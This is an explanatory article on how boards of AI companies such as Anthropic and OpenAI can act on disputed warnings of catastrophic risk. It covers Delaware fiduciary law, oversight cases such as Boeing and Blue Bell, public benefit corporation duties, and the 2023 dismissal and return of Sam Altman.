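# How AI Company Boards Act on Disputed Claims of Catastrophic Risk

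## Boards, ownership and disputed risk claims

A company's board of directors holds legal authority over it and appoints and removes its chief executive. At a company that builds advanced AI, the board may have to decide whether to slow or stop work on a model because someone believes it could lead to catastrophe, meaning mass deaths, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The warning may come from the company's own researchers or from outsiders who have tested the model. Management may have read the same test results and concluded that the model is safe enough. A risk claim is disputed when informed people disagree about it and no past event settles the matter.

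Waiting for better evidence of risk is expensive for an AI company, because it loses money each week that a finished model sits unused. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the document that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

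Some people also think that delay can reduce safety. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on its governance, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's founders believe it can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who shares that belief can take a warning seriously and still vote against a pause, fearing that a less careful competitor would take the lead. Directors may therefore disagree about how large the risk is and about whether a pause would reduce it.

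### Directors, managers and stockholders

Delaware law matters most here because Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. At any large company it does the latter. Directors meet periodically and many have other jobs, while managers decide day to day what to train, how to test it and when to release it. *The Delaware Way*, an explanatory article on the state's corporate-law site, describes the board's own work as long-term planning and strategy, and hiring and firing executives.

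Stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director with or without cause. Stockholders also vote on a few very large steps, such as selling substantially everything the company owns, under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. Owning shares does not give them the right to run the business, according to OpenCasebook, an online law textbook. A stockholder who thinks a model is dangerous cannot order the company to withhold it, but can try to change who sits on the board or can sue.

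Who votes therefore matters a good deal, and companies can decide this almost as they like. A charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic and OpenAI both use such arrangements.

### What a board can do about a warning

The mildest of a board's four main tools is to ask for information. A director may examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and under the Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB21*, the 2025 act that revised the inspection rules, a company that refuses must prove that the director's purpose is improper. ALM's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) describes the access of a director with a proper purpose as "virtually unfettered". One director can use this tool alone, but the other three require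 a vote. (On a seven-member board under the default rules, four directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough when few directors attend.) The inspection right covers only records that exist, so even the full set of test results may not reveal a danger that nobody tested for.

A board can also set conditions on a release, such as further tests, tighter security or a limit to a small group of customers. Conditions cost the company less than a halt, and directors who disagree about the size of a danger can often agree on conditions. The board can delegate this work, along with most of its other powers, to a committee. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for this purpose. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agreement with California's attorney general gives the SSC explicit authority to require changes to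 safety procedures and to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Stopping work altogether can mean stopping a release or a training run. A release has a date, so directors can ask to see the evidence beforehand. A training run goes on inside the company for weeks or months, with no natural point at which anyone has to consult the board, and a late halt may waste computing that the company has already paid for. Even for releases, the board is seldom the first to decide. At OpenAI, as Stokel-Walker explains, the chief executive or a designated alternative judges whether a model is safe enough. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to its board on such questions. The directors of both companies have general authority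 over the business and could step in, but they would first have to learn that there was a problem.

The last tool, replacing the chief executive, strengthens the other three because an executive who ignores a question or a condition can lose the job. It is also the hardest to use in a measured way. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but within days he had returned and most of those directors were leaving.

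### Three legal forms

A company's legal form determines whose interests its directors must serve. Miller (2023) argues that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must sincerely aim to maximise long-term value for shareholders. Such a board can still hold back a dangerous model if it does so for the shareholders' benefit, since lawsuits, new regulation and frightened customers all hurt shareholders. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), is incorporated in Texas (The D&O Diary, *The SpaceX xAI Merger*, 2026).

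A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It also has an unusual trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters.

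Conventional corporations and public benefit corporations (PBCs) differ most clearly when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, Gadinis said, but he bid so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing would have breached their duties. PBC directors have more room. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that Delaware's Court of Chancery has now held that they need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the public benefit. The difference is probably smaller for a decision to delay a model, since courts give directors of both kinds of company wide discretion over ordinary business. There is also little experience to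 draw on, because the listed PBCs that ABC News names, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic, and nobody expects their products to cause a catastrophe.

In the third form, a nonprofit controls a company. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must serve its purpose, and state attorneys general oversee them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, combines this form with the second. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls a PBC called OpenAI Group, which runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When the arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held only 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation therefore controls the Group without owning a majority of it,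 and a stock market listing need not change that. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

### Why these claims are hard for a board

The directors of an airline or a drug company can look at accident rates, trial results and insurance prices, which limit how far reasonable people can disagree about safety. AI company directors have no such record for catastrophe, and a few years without one add very little evidence. Suppose one director puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. Three years without a catastrophe would be 97% likely if the first director were right and 99.97% likely if the second were, so those years should hardly change either estimate. Each new model also differs from the ones in use during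 those years.

Expert opinion does not settle disputes about catastrophic risk. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave about 0.4%. Those figures predate ChatGPT and may have changed since. Individual researchers' published estimates range much more widely, from far below 0.1% to above 90%.

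A spread that wide can matter more than everything else in a decision. If a delay would cost a company $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. A director who thinks it lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000 will put the benefit at ten times the cost, while one who thinks the reduction is 1 in a million will put it at a hundredth of the cost. More careful work on the cost of delay would not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about a probability that neither can measure.

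The calculation differs for stockholders because most of the harm would fall on other people, and stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the delay serves their financial interests only if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 1,000, ten times the previous threshold. PBC directors must also weigh the losses to outsiders, but they owe outsiders no legal duty, and outsiders cannot sue to enforce this requirement. Only stockholders can sue, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

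The people who built a model usually understand it best. They also choose the tests, run them and write the summary that reaches the directors, and many of them work for executives who want to release it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should review such information critically. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow when the dispute is about whether a test measures what its designers think it measures. An airline's directors can turn to accident investigators who don't work for the airline. An AI company's board may be able to call on outside evaluators, but the company often decides what those evaluators see.

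### What outsiders can learn about boards

The evidence on how boards handle these claims is partial. Statutes, court decisions, charters and other governing documents establish what directors may do, but a board can hold a power for years without using it. Some governing documents are also not public, including the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Directors used their strongest power in the OpenAI crisis of 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, but that is one case. It may not be a case about catastrophic risk, since an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety.

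Companies also publish safety policies, which set out their rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and risk reports, which apply those rules to particular models. These documents contain what management was willing to publish and seldom include the directors' questions. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little. PBCs must report on their public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless their charter or bylaws provide for more.

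Publicly visible decisions, such as an announced pause, are more direct evidence of how boards act, but the announcement may not disclose whether the board or the chief executive ordered the pause. A warning that directors heard and rejected may leave no public trace, so the public record probably makes boards look readier to act than they are. Comparing companies has limited value because there are only a handful, and they differ in their founders, finances and products as well as in legal form.

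The public almost never sees board minutes, which would answer many of these questions. A stockholder of a Delaware company can demand them, but must state a proper purpose under oath and describe the records sought with reasonable particularity. The company may then impose confidentiality and redact anything not specifically related to that purpose, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025). The right normally does not cover emails between directors. To get those, a stockholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. Minutes usually become public through court filings in lawsuits.

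## What the law lets directors do

Directors of a Delaware company can lawfully give up a great deal of profit because of a warning that nobody can prove, or study the warning, disagree with it and carry on. Courts give the two decisions much the same protection and look mainly at how the directors reached them. There appears to be no ruling yet on a board's response to a claim of catastrophic AI risk, so lawyers have to reason from the leading cases in other areas, which concern a merger, a bank, contaminated ice cream and airliners.

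### The business judgment rule

When a stockholder challenges a board's decision, the court starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision served the company. Unless the stockholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court traced the rule to the statute that gives boards the power to manage the company. Judges who decided business questions afresh would be taking over that power.

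That case is also the best-known example of directors losing the rule's protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share when its shares were trading at $38. On 20 September 1980 he described the deal to the board for 20 minutes. The directors had not been told the subject beforehand and had no documents or valuation of the company, but they approved the sale within two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

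Nobody accused the directors of fraud or self-dealing, and the price was about 45% above the market. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law review note on the case, records that the court still found them grossly negligent, which is the standard for an uninformed decision, and held them personally liable. Directors must consider all the material information reasonably available to them before they decide. They may rely on reports from the company's officers, but the court required "good faith, not blind, reliance", and said that a few reasonable questions would have shown how little Van Gorkom knew about his own deal.

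An AI company's board would be in a similar position to Trans Union's if it approved a release after a short spoken assurance from the chief executive, or halted a model because one director had read an alarming article. The directors could protect themselves with fairly little effort by asking for the test results and hearing from people who disagree about them. They would not have to establish who is right, because a director who has studied inconclusive evidence is still informed. The court also noted that Trans Union faced no emergency, which suggests that directors could defend a quicker decision if they believed a danger might grow within days.

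*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Nearly every large company has one, so a stockholder seeking damages from its directors has to prove something worse than carelessness, such as disloyalty or bad faith, which the clause cannot cover. A court can still block a careless decision before it takes effect.

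### The oversight duty

The business judgment rule protects decisions, including a deliberate decision to do nothing, but not directors who never considered the matter. Their conduct comes under the oversight duty, which Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting central risks to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it.

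*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) shows how much discretion the law leaves directors. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the stockholders' claim because AmSouth's board had a reasonable reporting system, and the system's failure did not prove that the directors had acted in bad faith. Directors can be liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The court also classed such a failure of oversight as disloyalty, so a charter clause cannot excuse it.

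Stockholders did better against Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts that a listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people, and that the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside audits and a record of complying with food regulations, according to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. None of this involved the board. It had no food safety committee and no schedule for discussing food safety, and its minutes did not mention the repeated positive tests for listeria. The court let the suit go ahead. Directors have wide discretion over the design of a reporting system, but they must at least "try" to put one in place, according to the opinion as quoted in Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces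 Director Oversight Obligation* (2019).

*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied this reasoning to aircraft after two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing everyone on board. Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, called aircraft safety "essential and mission critical" to the company. She was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, so she took the stockholders' account as true. On that account, no board committee was responsible for safety, and the chief executive wrote to directors about it when he chose to, mostly to reassure them. Boeing's own analysis had found that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the plane's new flight-control software, and there was no evidence that management had told the board.

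After the first crash, Boeing's directors held an optional call. In February 2019 they formally resolved to delay their own investigation until regulators had finished theirs, and the second crash came a month later. Zurn allowed the stockholders to argue both that the board had no system for receiving safety information and that it had ignored the first crash as a warning. The directors replied that they had followed the regulator's certification of the aircraft, but Zurn held that satisfying a regulator is not board oversight. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

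Courts defer to directors' decisions, as the same ruling shows. After the crashes, Boeing's board let the chief executive retire with share awards it might have withheld, and the stockholders challenged that too. Zurn dismissed this part of the suit because the directors could reasonably have wanted to spare the company further bad publicity.

### Whether model safety is "mission critical"

*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the decision in a series of cases in which directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster. AI models resemble the products in those cases. They are the main thing that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, very large numbers of people use them, and the developers themselves describe them as potentially dangerous. In its share filing, Anthropic warns investors of "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's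 *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. A director of such a company would struggle to argue in court that safety was a minor part of the business. The case for treating AI safety as central is weaker at Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

A board could make a serious counterargument that judging a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is more like forecasting a business loss than like responding to a failed listeria test. Oversight cases usually concern compliance with law, and Zurn noted that outside regulators police aircraft safety, as they do food safety. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors responsible for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen the bank's losses on subprime mortgages.

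California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, weakens that defence. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law, and Delaware law bars directors from knowingly breaking the law for profit. A stockholder would find it far easier to plead that the board let the company violate its published framework than that the board underestimated a danger.

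A court would probably treat model safety as mission critical at a company whose main business is AI. The board would then need only a working system for keeping itself informed about safety, and directors would still decide how to act on what they learned. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (2022) explains that directors who create a reasonable system and monitor it in good faith have protection from claims that they failed in their duty of oversight. OpenAI's board can already point to its Safety and Security Committee in answer to such a claim, whereas Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards had no comparable committee.

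*Clovis Oncology* (2019), described in Delaware Lawyer (2020), may be the case most like a dispute over AI testing. Stockholders alleged that Clovis's directors had failed to oversee the clinical trial of a lung cancer drug and had let the company mislead the market about how well the drug worked. The claim survived because the directors had allegedly seen signs that management was counting results in a way the trial's protocol did not allow. An AI board that learned its managers were breaking their own testing rules to make a model look safer would have a similar problem, but an honest disagreement about what a test means would not create one.

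### Why oversight suits rarely succeed

The judge in *Caremark* called this claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. One reason is that the claim belongs to the company, and directors normally decide whether a company sues. Stockholders who want to sue on its behalf must first show that a majority of the board cannot make that decision fairly, usually because those directors probably face liability themselves. They must plead specific facts to show this before they can use the court's ordinary powers to obtain evidence.

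Stockholders who sue also have to show what directors knew. Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 44,100 documents by inspecting company records before they filed their complaint. The documents included an email in which one director proposed, days after the second crash, that the board spend a whole meeting on quality. Zurn treated the directors' own words as direct evidence that they knew the board had fallen short. Since Delaware changed its inspection rules in 2025, a stockholder would usually not get such emails. The Boeing suit might have survived without them, because Zurn was also willing to infer knowledge from the lack of any committee, schedule or minutes on safety.

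Finally, the stockholder must show a loss and connect it to the board. The losses at Blue Bell and Boeing followed deaths, and the loss at Clovis followed the failure of a drug. A disputed risk claim concerns something that has not happened, so a company that releases a dangerous model may make money for a while. If the catastrophe occurs, a suit to recover the stockholders' losses will be of little use to anyone else. The oversight duty is more likely to matter after a smaller accident, when a court could ask what the board had heard beforehand.

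### The balancing duty in a public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for practising lawyers by Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo. The main provisions are short, and their effect depends on how they combine.

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, and section 365(a) requires directors to balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people affected. The statute doesn't assign weights to these considerations, so a board could treat a 1-in-10,000 chance of mass deaths as decisive or as negligible without departing from a statutory formula.

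Under the safe harbour in section 365(b), a decision about the balance satisfies a director's duties if it is informed and disinterested, and if it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Those conditions are close to the business judgment rule. The practical difference is that PBC directors can say openly that a halt will probably cost stockholders money and that they are ordering it to protect other people, while directors of an ordinary corporation should be able to explain how it serves stockholders in the long run.

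Section 365(c) further reduces directors' risk of liability. A director does not have a conflict of interest merely by owning the company's shares, even though a release might raise their value. If the director has no other conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the charter clause that excuses damages. So even a director who gets the balance wrong and falls outside the safe harbour will usually pay nothing. The company can reverse the rule on bad faith and disloyalty in its charter.

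Under section 366, the two-yearly statement to stockholders has to cover

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people affected
- the standards that the board has adopted for measuring progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about how far the company has met the objectives
- an assessment of its success.

The board therefore chooses both the goals and the measures. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Section 366 does not require the statement to discuss a particular model or a warning that the board rejected, and an AI company may release several generations of models between statements. A charter or bylaws can require certification by an outside body.

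### Who may sue over the balance

The minimum holding for a suit over the balance, which at a listed company is the lesser of 2% of the shares and $2 million of stock, comes from section 367. Several stockholders can combine their shares to reach it. Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so 2% would be about $30 billion of stock. The $2 million limit therefore applies. At the $83 offer price that Anthropic (2026) announced, it comes to

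$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or 24,097 whole shares.

Any sizeable pension fund could hold that many shares, and so could 241 small investors with 100 shares each, suing together. An individual with only a handful of shares could not sue alone. The number required changes daily because the statute uses the market value on the day the plaintiffs file suit.

People harmed by the company cannot enforce the directors' duty to balance interests unless they own enough stock, but they can sue for their own injuries under ordinary tort law. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. In those suits, courts decide whether the company caused a particular death. Tort suits cannot require a board to weigh a risk properly before anyone is hurt, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns.

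### A worked lawsuit

Suppose a listed PBC with seven directors has a finished model that should earn $3 billion in the next quarter. An outside evaluator reports that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Management's tests suggest that it could not. The directors read both reports, question both teams at two meetings and vote five to two to withhold the model for three months. The share price falls from $83 to $70, and a pension fund with 26,000 shares decides to sue.

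The fall in share price that the fund wants to sue over has left its stake too small to sue alone. Its shares were worth $2.16 million before the announcement and are now worth $1.82 million. At $70 a share, the minimum is 28,572 shares, so the fund has to find other stockholders with at least 2,572 more. It must also have owned shares when the board made the decision, and must persuade the court that a majority of the directors could not fairly consider whether the company should sue. The directors' votes for the halt are not enough to show that.

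If the fund gets past those obstacles, the court will ask whether the directors were disinterested and informed, and whether any person of sound judgment could approve the halt. A large stake in a rival AI company would be a conflict of interest, but owning shares in this one is not, and directors who own them lost money by their own vote. The directors were informed because they had the reports in writing and questioned the people who wrote them. A person of sound judgment plainly could approve the halt when a qualified evaluator was warning of mass deaths, even if most experts would have sided with management. The fund therefore loses, even if later tests prove the evaluator wrong.

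Now suppose the directors hear the same evidence at the same two meetings and vote five to two to release the model. A stockholder who thinks they neglected the public benefit must meet the same $2 million requirement and faces the same three conditions. The directors are still informed, and they are still disinterested even though the release may raise the value of their shares. Management's tests also give a sensible person grounds to approve the release, so this stockholder loses too.

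The stockholder might try an oversight claim instead. Section 367's minimum holding may not apply, because that section covers suits to enforce the balance, though a court could decide that the claim is in substance a balancing suit. Either way, the claim fails because the board had a means of hearing the warning and considered it before rejecting it, rather than consciously ignoring it. There is also no loss to recover while the model is selling well.

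Different facts would change the result. If managers had kept the evaluator's report to themselves, and the board had no committee or regular agenda item through which it might have learned of it, the directors would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's. If the directors had received the report and decided not to look into it until after the launch, their position would resemble that of Boeing's directors. Releasing the model while knowing that this breached the company's legally required safety framework would be worse for them than either. In the first two cases, the stockholder would still have to wait for the company to suffer a loss. The law therefore gives directors very little reason to act on a warning, though it does give them good reason to hear it and record that they did.

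### Nonprofit directors

Directors of a nonprofit also owe duties of care and loyalty, but their loyalty is to the organisation's charitable purpose. At OpenAI, directors of the Foundation, which controls the business, are responsible for the mission, while directors of OpenAI Group have the duties of PBC directors, subject to a clause on safety in its charter. If the PBC in the worked example had a nonprofit parent, the parent's directors could support the halt without explaining the lost $3 billion to any investor, although they would still have reason to care about money that would have funded the charity's work.

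The state attorney general enforces these duties. For OpenAI, that means the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. An attorney general can ask a court to remove directors or stop a transaction that would violate the charity's purpose, without owning shares or waiting for a financial loss. The office is therefore the closest thing in corporate law to a representative of the public. Donors and members of the public generally cannot bring such a case themselves. Elon Musk, an early donor, still sued over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins, and Fortune reports that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

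Attorneys general have large workloads, other priorities and few AI specialists. Courts also respect the judgment of nonprofit directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. An attorney general who challenged the release in the worked example would have to show that it was inconsistent with OpenAI's charitable purpose, and the directors could answer that putting useful AI in people's hands is part of that purpose.

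### Permission and accountability

Some observers conclude that practical limits, not the law, hold directors back. These limits include what directors know, whether employees would follow them and whether the company can afford to wait. On this view, a board that wants to stop a model can do so even at great expense and expect to win any lawsuit, especially if the company is a PBC. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, treats the filing as clear about who can pause a release and urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

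Critics answer that directors' discretion is a weak safeguard if nobody can hold them to account for how they use it. The safe harbour protects complacent boards as well as cautious ones. Voting does not solve this problem, because Anthropic's stockholders have limited power to replace directors, and most people whom a catastrophe would harm own no shares.

Both descriptions of the law are accurate. The disagreement is about what directors will do when the law leaves them free, and about who could supervise them better. Stockholders can sue, but they would often prefer the profitable choice. A court can't tell any better than a board whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%, so a rule that punished wrong answers would mostly punish bad luck. Making directors more independent of investors is also risky. A paper described in Fortune warns of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream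 company whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to defend its social mission. According to the paper, guardians of this kind can hurt investors and also defeat the mission they are supposed to protect.

Stronger procedural duties look more workable than liability for the decision itself. A charter could require the board to hear any serious internal or external warning, write down its reasons for rejecting one and publish an outside certification of its safety record. Delaware law already allows companies to adopt these requirements but does not oblige them to.

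Court rulings are a poor guide to how often boards use their freedom. Directors who quietly impose a condition on a release are rarely sued, and those who reject a warning that proves wrong almost never are. The directors of Blue Bell and Boeing were sued because people had died and, according to the stockholders, the boards had barely discussed safety beforehand. Such cases don't show how a court would treat a board that carefully studied a forecast of catastrophe and decided to accept the risk.

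## The 2023 removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. The dismissal was drastic, whereas stockholders had sued the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing for doing too little. Several of the OpenAI directors' complaints concerned what Altman had told them about safety reviews, so the episode tested whether an AI company's board can act once it stops trusting management's reports.

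The first detailed accounts came from the press and from a 2025 book on Altman by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Sworn evidence came later from the lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024. Lawyers deposed the main participants in 2025, and a jury in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026. The witnesses were not neutral. Altman was a defendant, and some others had since founded rival companies or still held a financial interest in OpenAI. But lawyers for both sides could ask them how they knew what they claimed.

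### The board and its powers

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In announcing Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the governing body for all its activities. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) includes a 2018 term sheet that advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and stated that directors owed fiduciary duties only to the nonprofit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on who ran the company.

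Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Dismissing Altman over his own and Brockman's opposition took four votes, so the three outsiders needed Sutskever's.

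In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which changed the balance of the board.

The remaining directors could not agree on whom to add. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's deposition, in which she said that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over appointing another AI safety specialist and had generally proposed people with startup backgrounds. In April 2023 Altman also suggested that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, since Quora sold a product that used several companies' models. The directors had earlier agreed that a conflict disqualified a director only if they were closely involved with a company training competing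 models, which Quora was not doing. Toner inferred that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. The complaint did have some basis, because D'Angelo was both a customer of OpenAI and one of its directors.

### What directors had been told

In her own deposition, also quoted by Heath, McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed to the dismissal:

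- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.
- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that safety board's review.
- He had not informed directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.
- He had misrepresented McCauley as thinking that Toner should leave the board.
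- He had misrepresented the legal department as saying that GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the safety board's review.

OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which relied largely on management to learn what the DSB had decided.

Hagey reported that Toner asked for proof that the three enhancements had been approved and found that the DSB had approved only one. McCauley's testimony confirms that Altman's claim counted against him but does not give the number approved, so that detail rests on Hagey's reporting. If it is right, this is the most troubling item for a board trying to oversee risk, because the DSB's records held a plain answer and directors had the wrong one until one of them asked to see the evidence.

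*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports trial testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful. By her account, Microsoft skipped the review, so the complaint against Altman is that he did not disclose it.

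The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is the most direct. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer. She answered no when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. McCauley said directors had seen screenshots about the matter.

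The release of ChatGPT involved a failure to inform the board rather than a false statement. According to the trial notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the release. Zilis is close to Musk and has children with him, but her testimony on this point agrees with Toner's and McCauley's.

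Directors also had complaints unrelated to safety. At a dinner, D'Angelo heard questions about OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. When he followed up, the board learned that Altman owned the fund. Altman was serving as an independent director, which was supposed to mean that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. After hearing the evidence in court, Field and Lopatto described the fund in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026) as the primary reason for the dismissal. But *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

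Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Under cross-examination, he refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, instead blaming miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the case against Altman amounted to "character assassination".

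Altman's reply is mainly about his intentions. These matter a great deal in judging him, but directors who are told that three enhancements passed review when only one did are misinformed whatever he intended. His intent does affect the choice of remedy. If the errors were honest, the board could have had the DSB report to it directly. If he was trying to keep information from directors, that would have helped only until he found a way around it.

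### The memo and the vote

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever told her he had serious concerns about Altman. After further discussions, the three outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Because he feared leaks, he sent it in a form that would disappear. He testified that he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

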